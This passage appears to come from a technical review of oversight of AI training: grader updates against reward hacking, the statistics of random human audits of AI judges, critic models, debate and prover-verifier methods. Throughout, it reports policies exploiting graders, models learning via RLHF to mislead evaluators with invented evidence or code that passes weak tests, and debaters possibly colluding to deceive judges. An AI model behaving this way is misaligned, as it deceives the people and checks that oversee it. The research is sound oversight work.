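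These are large improvements over the baselines, but they come from two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. The expert also judged the final policies, so the results measure how well a policy learned one model's preferences. That model was stronger than the policy and could assess everything the policy wrote. Updating the grader may help less once a policy is more capable than its expert. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) argues that debate is more likely to keep working in that situation, because the policy helps the judge.

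### From gradings to hours

Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs four minutes for a 1,000-word story. Reading 3,000 stories would take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. This is a reasonable estimate for the prompting method, where most gradings need only a score.

Fine-tuning needs a written critique of every story. The reported savings imply about 7,500 gradings for the smallest story setting and 50,000 for the largest, compared with 150,000 for direct training. If writing a critique takes another six minutes, the smallest setting would take 1,250 hours and the largest about 8,300. Direct training needs only scores, so its 150,000 gradings would take 10,000 hours. Fine-tuning would then reduce labour eightfold instead of twentyfold in the smallest setting, and by only 17% in the largest.

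Research plans would cost more to grade than stories, since few people are qualified and each plan takes longer to assess. At half an hour each, the first batch of 3,000 plans would take 1,500 hours.

### Written feedback and scores

Fine-tuning on scores alone would take less work, but it performed much worse. Ye and Benton trained another story grader to predict only the expert's score, using as many gradings as in their largest setting. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but it soon fell again as the policy changed. Graders trained on full critiques lasted much longer.

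A likely reason is that a score comes without an explanation. If one story gets 55 and another gets 70, the grader could attribute the gap to length, subject or any other difference between the stories. A critique might point out that the ending contradicts the opening, a criticism that also applies to stories unlike those in the training data. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* makes a similar argument against learning from simple comparisons, which carry very little information. One choice between two answers provides at most one bit, and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 provides fewer than seven.

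The critiques were useful even without the scores. In a variant called context distillation, the researchers showed the grader model the expert's critique and let it write its own grading of the story. They discarded gradings that mentioned the critique and trained the grader on the rest. This recovered about 80% of the gap with or without the expert's score. Human experts could therefore skip the scoring, which people often find hard to do consistently.

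The comparison doesn't prove that the extra information made the grader last longer, because one kind of grader also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other produced a number directly. A fairer test would train a grader that reasons in writing but learns only from the expert's scores, and would give both graders the same amount of expert time. Under the reading and writing times assumed above, an expert could score five stories in the time it takes to critique two.

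### Random outputs did as well as selected ones

To reduce the number of critiques, a developer might ask for feedback only on the most informative outputs. Ye and Benton tried two ways to choose these outputs for the grading prompt. In one, they had the cheap grader score each story ten times and picked the stories whose scores varied most relative to their average. In the other, they picked the stories where the cheap grader and the expert disagreed most about how the story compared with others on the same topic.

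Neither rule produced a grader that agreed with the expert more than graders built from randomly chosen examples did. A prompt can hold only five to ten graded examples, and the results of two prompts based on the same examples differed more than the average results of the different selection rules. Selecting by disagreement wouldn't save expert time either, since the expert has to grade every candidate first. The test covered only prompts, so it doesn't show whether selection would help with fine-tuning, where RLTHF gained from a method that included targeted labels.

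Choosing by uncertainty did help in Asghari, Chute and colleagues' *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a Google DeepMind study. Their policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which answer in each pair people would prefer, and the system selected the pair where the predictions varied most for feedback. A larger reward model simulated the human choices. Selecting pairs this way worked better than selecting them at random when the system updated its own reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. Unlike Ye and Benton's prompts, which used a handful of examples, the system's reward model learned from every selected comparison, so the benefits could accumulate over thousands of comparisons.

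### Correlation as a warning sign

Ye and Benton use the correlation between the cheap grader's advantages and the expert's to estimate, before training against the cheap grader, whether it can still improve the policy. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of the policy's answers to the same prompt.

To see why this matters, let $R_{\text{exp}}$ be the expert's score and $A_{\text{pr}}$ the advantage according to the cheap grader, or proxy. A small training step makes each answer $y$ more or less likely in proportion to that advantage:

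$$\Delta\pi(y\mid x) \approx \eta\,\pi(y\mid x)\,A_{\text{pr}}(x,y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The average expert score $J_{\text{exp}}$ then changes by

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \Delta\pi(y\mid x)\,R_{\text{exp}}(x,y)\Big] \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[R_{\text{exp}}A_{\text{pr}}\big]$$

The proxy's advantages average zero for each prompt, so subtracting the expert's average score for that prompt changes nothing. This gives

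$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[A_{\text{exp}}A_{\text{pr}}\big]$$

The expert's score should therefore rise if the two advantages usually have the same sign. Dividing by their standard deviations for each prompt and then averaging over prompts gives a correlation between −1 and 1.

Suppose the expert gives four stories on one topic 70, 60, 50 and 40, so their advantages are 15, 5, −5 and −15. The cheap grader gives the same stories 78, 82, 74 and 66, so its advantages are 3, 7, −1 and −9. The correlation between the two sets of advantages is 0.83, and training should help. Later in the run, the expert gives four new stories the same scores as before, but the grader gives them 91, 94, 92 and 95. The correlation is now −0.71, and training would make the worse stories more likely. The grader's average score has risen from 75 to 93, so a developer who watched only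 the average would think the stories had improved.

In practice, the correlation is more useful for comparing similar graders than for predicting how a training run will go. It fell during training, usually faster with graders that were easier to exploit. But in some later rounds the expert's scores dropped while the correlation was still positive, and estimates based on the same reasoning mostly predicted improvement even when quality was falling. The derivation describes one small step, while policies sometimes deteriorated abruptly. In one run, the stories became extremely long and switched between languages.

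A high correlation at the start also doesn't show that a grader will keep agreeing with the expert as training continues. Ye and Benton took graders from successive rounds of fine-tuning and used each to train a new policy from scratch. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on early outputs, but after several hundred steps, those from later rounds agreed more. The second- and third-round graders recovered the whole gap, while the first-round grader, which had learned only from the untrained policy's outputs, did not. The later graders had also seen more gradings in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fresh outputs.

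Measuring the correlation also takes a lot of expert time. A clean estimate needs about 1,000 gradings, or 67 hours of reading at four minutes per story. Checking 100 stories takes less than seven hours and directly measures whether quality has fallen. The correlation is therefore more useful for choosing between graders during a pause than for deciding when to pause.

### When to pause

Fixed intervals are the simplest schedule. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early Anthropic paper, describes updating the reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. Ye and Benton found that fine-tuning worked with a range of reasonable intervals. With a fixed schedule, experts can plan their work, and the developer doesn't have to pay for frequent checks. But an interval that suits one grader may be much too long for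 another. The score-only grader failed within 200 steps, so a pause every 500 or 800 steps would have come too late.

Regular checks are safer when the policy can quickly exploit the grader, but they detect a decline only after it has happened. The developer can limit the damage by saving the policy at each check and going back to the last good version. The developer can also restart from the original policy with the newest grader, an approach supported by both Wolf and colleagues' experiments and Ye and Benton's retraining test. Restarting takes more computing time but no additional labels.

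Asghari and colleagues' results favour much more frequent updates. Their system with continuous updates and selected pairs needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a policy trained on 200,000 choices collected in advance. They also tested a version that retrained both models every 25,600 choices, but it hadn't made its first update by 20,000. The paper's claim of a thousandfold saving at a million choices is an extrapolation. Continuous updating also needed a small constant added to the learning signal, because earlier versions suddenly got worse partway through training.

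Such frequent updates are practical when people quickly choose between two answers, since 64 raters could each label one pair in a few minutes. They are much less practical when experts write critiques. An update with 1,500 critiques at ten minutes each takes 250 hours, so ten experts would need more than three working days.

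## Random human audits of the automated judge

Before relying on a judge or a reward model for another stage of training, a developer needs to know how often it is wrong. The developer can't measure this from escalated cases, which overrepresent doubtful verdicts and leave out errors in the cases that nobody reviewed. In the fact-checking study, more than half of the AI's errors were in those unreviewed cases.

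Suppose a judge gives 10,000 verdicts, and people review the 1,000 with the lowest confidence and find 400 errors. The overall error rate is 4% if the other 9,000 verdicts are all correct and 94% if they are all wrong. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive these limits and show that the reviewed labels alone can't narrow them. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, which arises when doctors follow up mainly on patients with worrying test results.

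A random audit avoids this bias because it gives every verdict a known chance of human review. In the simplest version, all verdicts have the same chance, and the error rate in the sample estimates the overall error rate. If the chances differ, the developer weights each reviewed verdict by the inverse of its chance, so a verdict with a 1-in-50 chance of review counts as 50 verdicts.

### How many cases to check

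If a judge's true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random cases would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. A developer who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The upper limit after $n$ cases without an error is about $3/n$. A judge with a true error rate of 0.5% would usually fail this test, because an audit of 300 cases would find at least one error 78% of the time, and a single error raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

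To estimate an error rate $\theta$ with a standard error of $\tau$, the developer needs

$$n = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{\tau^2}$$

random cases. A 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, so a margin of two percentage points means $\tau = 0.02/1.96 = 0.0102$. For an error rate near 8%, this gives $0.08\times 0.92/0.0102^2$, or about 707 cases. Halving the margin to one point takes four times as many. The total number of verdicts hardly matters, and 707 cases are enough whether the judge has given 100,000 verdicts or ten million.

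Measuring rare errors requires much larger audits. If one verdict in 1,000 approves an answer with dangerous instructions, an audit of 300 cases has a 74% chance of containing no such verdict. An audit needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of containing at least one, and about 15,000 to estimate the rate to within half its value.

Stratified sampling helps if the developer can guess where the serious errors are. The developer divides the verdicts into groups, samples at random within each, and weights the results by group size. If 500 of 10,000 verdicts concern drug doses, a simple random audit of 300 would include about 15 of them. A developer who instead checks 150 verdicts about doses and 150 others might find 12 errors in the first group (8%) and six in the second (4%). The overall estimate is then $0.05\times 8\% + 0.95\times 4\% = 4.2\%$. The unweighted share, 18 errors in 300,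 would be too high at 6%. If the set contained ten dangerous verdicts and all of them concerned doses, the 150 checks in that group would find at least one 97% of the time. The overall estimate is less precise than a simple random audit would give, because only 150 checks cover the other 95% of the verdicts.

The judge's confidence can also define the groups, even if it is badly calibrated, because the method uses it only to sort answers. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, using the stored answer key in place of people. With 200 labels, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 2.5 points when each confidence group got labels in proportion to its size. By the formula above, simple random sampling would be off by about 2.8 points, so grouping saved roughly a fifth of the labels. Giving every group the same number of labels raised the typical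 error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in the high-confidence group, which got few of the labels.

### Using the judge's verdicts on the other cases

An audit can also correct the judge's estimate of how good the policy is. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new policy's answers to the old one's. The judge has compared 10,000 pairs of answers, one from each policy, and people have compared a random 500 of those pairs. The developer could use the human labels alone, but that would discard the judge's 10,000 verdicts, and relying only on those verdicts would leave the judge's bias in the estimate.

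Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, combines the two. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the judge prefers the new answer in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_i$ record the human preference in the same way. With $N$ verdicts and $n$ audited pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{audit}} (Y_i - f_i)$$

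The first term is the judge's average verdict. The second is the average difference between the human verdicts and the judge's on the audited pairs. Because those pairs are random, the estimate's expected value is $\mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[Y-f] = \mathbb{E}[Y]$, so the judge's bias cancels however large it is. Suppose the judge picks the new answer in 54% of all pairs. In the audit of 500 pairs, people overrule it 35 times for the old answer and 25 times for the new one. The correction is $(25-35)/500$, or −2 points, and the estimate is 52%.

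If the audited pairs are separate from the 10,000, the variances of the two terms add up:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(Y-f)}{n}$$

With a true rate near one half, $\text{Var}(Y)$ and $\text{Var}(f)$ are both about 0.25. If the judge disagrees with people on 12% of pairs, equally often in each direction, $\text{Var}(Y-f)$ is 0.12. The 500 human labels alone give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/500} = 0.022$. Adding the judge reduces it to $\sqrt{0.25/10{,}000 + 0.12/500} = 0.016$, which would take about 940 human labels without the judge. If the audited pairs are among the 10,000, the errors in the two terms partly offset each other, and matching the resulting precision would take about 990 human labels.

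The cancellation depends on a judge that hasn't learned from the audited cases. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if the judge has learned from them, its errors on those cases look too small and the confidence interval is too narrow. A developer who wants to retrain the reward model on audit labels should finish the estimate first, then draw a new sample to audit the new model. If labels are too scarce for that, the developer can use cross-prediction (Zrnic and Candès, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023), which uses the same labelled set both to train a predictor and to correct it.

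### When the judge saves human labels

Adding the judge can also make an estimate less precise. Suppose people accept 90% of a policy's answers and the judge again disagrees with them 12% of the time. The human labels now have a lower variance ($\text{Var}(Y) = 0.09$) than the differences between human and judge verdicts (0.12), so the correction adds more noise than the extra verdicts remove.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight $\lambda$, chosen from the data, in both terms of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 removes the judge's verdicts from the formula.

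Another correction, long used for medical screening tests, relies on two error rates. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of the correct answers and a share $a$ of the wrong ones, it accepts $q = s\theta + a(1-\theta)$ overall. The developer estimates $s$ and $a$ from the audit and solves for the true share of correct answers:

$$\theta = \frac{q-a}{s-a}$$

The table applies the variance formulas to a judge that disagrees with people on 12% of 10,000 cases, equally often in each direction. It shows how many human labels, used alone, would give the same precision as an audit of 500 cases.

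| Method | People accept 50% | People accept 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 500 | 500 |
| Error-rate correction | 610 | 60 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 940 | 360 |
| The same, with the best weight | 1,110 | 560 |

The error-rate correction does so badly in the last column because this judge accepts 60% of wrong answers and 93% of correct ones. The correction divides by the difference between these rates, which is small enough to magnify every sampling error.

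Choi and colleagues used eight models to judge each other's answers to text questions, and the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings. On questions with images, it never did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking answers directly. Even in the six successful pairings, the judge saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from 9 cents to $21.55. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found that none of seven judges beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini did on the easier AlpacaEval.

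Both papers tested the error-rate correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which methods like prediction-powered inference are strictly more precise, so a different formula might have reduced the human labels needed for some of those judges. The possible savings are modest. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge's scores and people's. At that level, adding the judge's scores makes a sample of human labels about as precise as one 1.5 times its size.

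### Checking doubtful cases more often

A developer can give doubtful cases a higher chance of review without losing the benefits of a random audit, as long as every case keeps some chance. In active statistical inference, case $i$ has a probability $\pi_i$ of human review, and the estimate from Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_i + (Y_i - f_i)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

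where $\xi_i$ is 1 if a person checks the case and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $\pi_i$ makes up for the cases that nobody checked. If every $\pi_i$ is the same, this is prediction-powered inference.

Zrnic and Candès prove that the best review probabilities are proportional to the typical size of the judge's error. For two-way verdicts, this means the square root of the chance that the verdict is wrong. Suppose the judge is wrong on 40% of 2,000 doubtful cases and on 5% of 8,000 confident ones, which again makes 12% overall. With 500 checks, each doubtful case should have a 10.4% chance of review and each confident case a 3.7% chance, so about 207 checks go to doubtful cases and 293 to confident ones. The audit is then worth about 1,250 human labels instead of 990. More than half of the checks still go to confident cases, which an ordinary escalation rule would never send to a person.

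In practice, the developer has to estimate these chances. For two-way verdicts, Zrnic and Candès start with sampling probabilities proportional to the model's estimated chance of being wrong, without the square root. In this example, that would be no better than uniform sampling, even with a perfectly calibrated judge, because the confident cases would get too few checks. But they also mix in uniform sampling, and an equal mix recovers almost all of the gain.

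Mixing in uniform sampling also protects against overconfidence. When a judge is so sure of a verdict that it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of human review, an error found there counts as 1,000 cases and moves an estimate based on 10,000 cases by ten percentage points. If half of 500 checks are instead chosen uniformly at random, no error counts as more than 40 cases. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) confirms that poor uncertainty scores can make estimates from uncertainty-based sampling very noisy, and proposes a more robust sampling rule. Because AI judges make many confident errors, a developer should choose a large share of the checks uniformly at random.

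*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole categories of evaluation. It recommends collecting more human ratings in the categories where the judge predicts them poorly, and shows how to calculate how many to collect before a study begins.

### Full labels or cheaper comparisons

People can give an auditor's answer in more than one form. They can score an output themselves, or look at scores from two AI judges and say which is closer to the truth. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, work out how to divide a budget between the two. A comparison costs 1 unit and a full label, which also reveals the comparison, costs $\rho$ units. With $n_{\text{full}}$ full labels and $n_{\text{comp}}$ cases with only a comparison, the budget $B$ requires

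$$\rho\, n_{\text{full}} + n_{\text{comp}} \le B$$

Comparisons are worth collecting when $\rho$, the cost of a full label divided by the cost of a comparison, is greater than the same ratio for the information each adds to the AI scores. For example, if a full label adds five times as much information as a comparison, comparisons are worth collecting when a full label costs more than five times as much.

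Comparisons can't entirely replace full labels. If two judges score a request's politeness at 14 and 18 and a person says that 14 is closer, the true score could be 15 or 5. Both judges might be far too generous, and we couldn't learn by how much from any number of such comparisons. Dong and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of full labels approaches zero, unless the full labels add nothing to the comparisons.

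The researchers tested their method by estimating how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe" in 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model were the two judges. The method gave shorter confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on full labels, and the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But the researchers used the stored ratings to calculate which judge's score was closer to the human score, instead of asking people, so the comparisons were never wrong. They assumed that a full label costs 20 to 200 times as much as a comparison, but a person may need to do most of the work of scoring a request to decide which score is closer. The method also started with 1,000 full labels that didn't count towards the budget.

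The choice between a comparison and a full label hardly arises when a verdict has only two options. If two judges disagree, saying which one is right already gives a full label, and if they agree, a comparison can't show whether both are wrong.

### When the human label is wrong

The calculations so far have treated the human label as correct. Suppose instead that a judge is wrong in 8% of cases, and that auditors notice 80% of its errors but also mark 5% of its correct verdicts as wrong. The measured error rate will be $0.80\times 8\% + 0.05\times 92\% = 11\%$. A larger sample will narrow the confidence interval around 11% without bringing the estimate closer to 8%.

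If the auditors' own error rates are known, the formula for correcting a judge's errors also corrects for theirs: $(0.11-0.05)/(0.80-0.05) = 0.08$. This correction raises the number of cases needed for a margin of two points from 707 to about 1,670, not counting the labels needed to measure the auditors. Choi and colleagues point out that if the auditors' reliability is unknown, one label per case generally can't identify the true rate. The developer then needs several labels per case or an expert to settle a subset of the cases. Planted errors can also help measure how many errors auditors miss.

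False alarms are a particular problem for rare errors. If one verdict in 1,000 is dangerously wrong and auditors wrongly flag 5% of the rest, an audit of 3,000 cases produces about 150 false alarms and finds at most about three dangerous errors. A second person therefore has to check every flagged case. This removes false alarms but doesn't find the errors the first auditor missed.

The auditors should also work without seeing the judge's verdict, since people tend to accept an AI's answer. They also have to be more accurate than the people who label routine cases. In the fact-checking study, the AI was more accurate than the crowdworkers, so an audit by them would have mostly measured their own mistakes.

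### Repeating the audit as the policy changes

An audit, like a calibration set, goes out of date when the policy changes. The judge in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 80% of the policy's answers are correct at the time of the audit, the judge accepts 78%, and prediction-powered inference adds two points. If training then moves to harder problems and only 50% of the answers are correct, the judge accepts 60%. Adding the old two-point correction gives 62%, which is 12 points too high.

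The error-rate correction gives the right answer here, since $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30) = 0.50$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favours it for this reason despite its lower precision. But it works only if $s$ and $a$ stay the same, and a policy trained against the judge is likely to raise $a$ by learning which wrong answers the judge accepts. Fiedler warns that a mismatch between the audited answers and later ones can bias a correction without the available diagnostics detecting it. It is safest to draw a new sample from the current policy's outputs after any substantial training.

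Small repeated audits often miss a gradual decline in the judge's accuracy. If its error rate rises from 8% to 12%, two audits of 300 cases each will show a statistically significant difference only 37% of the time. With 707 cases each, they will do so 71% of the time. Ten audits of that size require 7,070 labels, or about 470 hours of reading at four minutes per short story. A developer who can't spend that much time could audit most heavily before decisions that are hard to reverse, such as adopting a new reward model.

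A developer can also audit a few cases every day and update the estimate continuously. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one analysis at a planned time, so if the developer checks it daily, the chance that it misses the true value at least once is much higher than 5%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method whose intervals remain valid however often the developer looks. In its tests, they stayed valid even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of cases, because their validity depends on the random choice of audits. Worse judges only increase the number of human labels needed. The daily samples have to come from the same population, so a policy update is a reason to start a new estimate.

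Between audits, the developer can track the share of answers that the judge accepts, which requires no human labels. A sudden change is a good reason to bring the next audit forward, but a steady share is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The judge in the example accepted 78% of answers when 80% were correct. Suppose the share of correct answers fell to 60%, but the policy learned to get 60% of its wrong answers accepted instead of 30%. The judge would still accept 78% of answers.

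## Human judgement when the model knows more than its evaluators

Random audits and escalation both depend on people who can recognise a wrong verdict. The cost rule favours asking a person only when that person is more likely than the AI judge to be right, and such cases become rarer as the judge improves.

Suppose a judge gets 200 of 1,000 verdicts wrong. Reviewers who check every verdict correct 100 of these errors but wrongly overrule 5% of the 800 correct verdicts, for a net reduction of 60 errors. A later judge gets only 20 verdicts wrong, and because those cases are the hardest, the reviewers correct just four. If they still overrule 5% of the correct verdicts, they add 49 new errors. An escalation rule would help only if it sent reviewers the four correctable errors and fewer than about 80 correct verdicts.

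### Approval for answers that look right

Training on human approval adds another problem, because a policy can win approval without being right. Suppose evaluators approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and half of the policy's answers are correct, so the approval rate is 65%. If the policy learns to get 60% of its answers right, approval rises to 70%. Approval also rises to 70% if its accuracy stays the same but its wrong answers become convincing enough that evaluators approve half of them. Both changes increase the reward by the same amount, and on questions too hard for the policy, it can increase the reward only by making its wrong answers more convincing.

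Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used ordinary RLHF to train one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. Training raised the models' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often they were correct.

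| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators chose between two answers and did worse than chance. The model trained on this task supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programs written by the other model became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. The reward for programs encouraged this because it went to any program that passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues designed it to imitate evaluators, who they had found wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

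In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code. The reward models for the story task weren't given the story, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy was given only the beginning of each story, and in 86–88% of examples that wasn't enough to determine the answer. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

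Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment in the second row with full stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether people would have found this model's wrong answers more convincing.

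Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

Their human results are good evidence that training can make errors harder to catch when the reward model can't check an answer and the policy can't find the right one, but poor evidence of how often this happens in a well-built pipeline. They also don't show what happens when a model knows more than its evaluators, because the evaluators could read the whole story and the policy couldn't. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead is real, and say that production systems trained on users' feedback have already shown the effect.

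### Judging with a critic's help

People can often confirm an error they would not have found themselves. A developer can therefore train a second model to point out possible flaws for people to check.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether criticisms written by a model help people find flaws in summaries. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their human writer had deliberately made hard to notice. Labellers found that flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% when they also saw eight of the model's criticisms. The help didn't seem to make them careless. The people who had written the summaries judged 71% of the criticisms from assisted labellers valid, compared with 73% from unassisted ones. Labellers also criticised more of the model's own summaries, 78% with help and 54% without.

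A critic can help only with flaws that it describes. Saunders and colleagues found that models were better at classifying answers as flawed than at explaining the flaws, and saw no sign that the gap narrowed in larger models. A developer could still use these classifications to decide which answers to escalate, but the person reviewing them would have to find the flaws alone.

OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a critic built from a GPT-4 model and described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded their changes. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used those ratings to train CriticGPT. Knowing the bug made it much easier for contractors to tell a good critique from one that only sounded expert.

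CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its critiques found about as many problems as the model alone and made fewer false claims, so they contributed mainly by removing the model's mistakes.

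McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read the critique confirmed a serious one 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly badly. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers where the critic reported a problem. If it flagged a quarter of the answers, for example, the confirmed problems would make up 6% of the whole set, the same share the second contractor found. But people would have reviewed only a quarter of the answers to find them, so the critic would still help decide which answers to escalate.

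Finding more bugs doesn't guarantee better verdicts. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, a co-author of the CriticGPT paper, described a more direct experiment in which people judged whether a program was correct without running it, and the researchers checked their verdicts with automated tests. People with the critic did slightly better on average, but the difference could have been noise. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on the assisted reviews. They warn that a critic may introduce a new, consistent bias into human labels, which could make the trained policy worse.

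By late 2025, OpenAI was using AI to review its own code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI now writes more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz reports that an AI reviews every code change proposed inside the company, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. These reactions suggest the comments are useful, but they are little evidence of how many bugs the reviewer misses, since developers can't react to a comment it never made. The code generator and the reviewer are also part of the same Codex model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz also names over-reliance by developers as a new risk.

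If critiques become too difficult to judge, people could evaluate a critique of the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that this helped people in its experiments. It suggests that each further level moves attention from details to general principles, and that people are better at comparing arguments than at rating an answer from scratch. It recommends training models to better identify critical errors, since a critique that only averages earlier opinions adds nothing. One weakness of the method is that a person who reads only the last few levels is unlikely to notice a flaw that no critique mentions.

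### Judging a debate

In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and try to refute each other, and a judge picks the winner. Suppose the question is whether a supplier can raise its prices under a 3,000-page contract. One debater cites a clause that allows increases, and the other cites a later clause that caps them at 2% a year. The judge has to read only those two clauses, as long as each debater would have exposed any important omission by the other.

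Debate has helped most where the debaters could see information the judge couldn't. In the earlier studies McAleese and colleagues cite, judges answered multiple-choice questions about short stories they hadn't read, and they were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. That fits the theory, because a persuasive debater can also be better at exposing a false claim.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) tested debate with AI judges of different strengths. The debaters argued for three rounds, and the judge saw only the transcript. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges were right more often, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. Results were similar on two other sets of questions. On a fourth set, of simple yes-or-no questions, neither the judge's strength nor the debaters' made much difference.

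The evidence from people is weaker. In experiments by Recchia and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, arguments for both answers had no clear overall benefit. But the two sides never responded to each other, so neither study tested the rebuttals that are supposed to expose a false argument.

Even with rebuttals, a debate works only if the true side is easier to defend. Engels and colleagues point out that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true, and that advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge. If the debaters in the contract example cooperated in this way, neither would mention the second clause.

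A related method, which Leike calls checkability training, trains the model to write solutions that people can check. One model, the honest prover, tries to solve a problem and convince a small verifier that its solution is right. A sneaky prover tries to convince the same verifier of a wrong solution, and the verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Unlike debaters, the provers have fixed roles and never respond to each other.

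The researchers used grade-school mathematics problems and gave human judges 45 seconds for each solution. As training went on, people became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions, even though only the small verifier had taken part in the training. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its work. But training with the verifier left the honest prover solving fewer problems than the model could have solved. Leike suggests letting the model reason freely and then write a separate, readable solution, which the researchers hadn't tried.

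### Judging parts of a task

A developer can also divide a task that is too large for one person into parts that people can judge, but a flaw may not be visible in any single part. Suppose one code change removes a password check because another file performs the same check, and a second change removes the check from that file. A reviewer who sees only one of the changes could reasonably approve it.

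McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to localise, and that they didn't test such cases. Trębacz reports that OpenAI's later code reviewer worked significantly better when it could consult the whole code base than when it saw only the changed lines, which is some evidence that context matters.

Who divides the task also matters. In Xu and colleagues' study of nine question sources, an AI divided a conversation with a malicious gardening tutor into questions about gardening, so nobody had a chance to report the malicious link. The participants in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* had a better experience when they divided exam questions themselves. Many asked the assistant for separate facts before asking for an answer. Others turned each answer option into its own true-or-false question and restarted the chat each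 time to expose contradictions. They always knew the original question and could notice if the parts no longer addressed it. But the study didn't measure these strategies separately, so the evidence for them is the participants' own notes.

### Labelling only what people can judge

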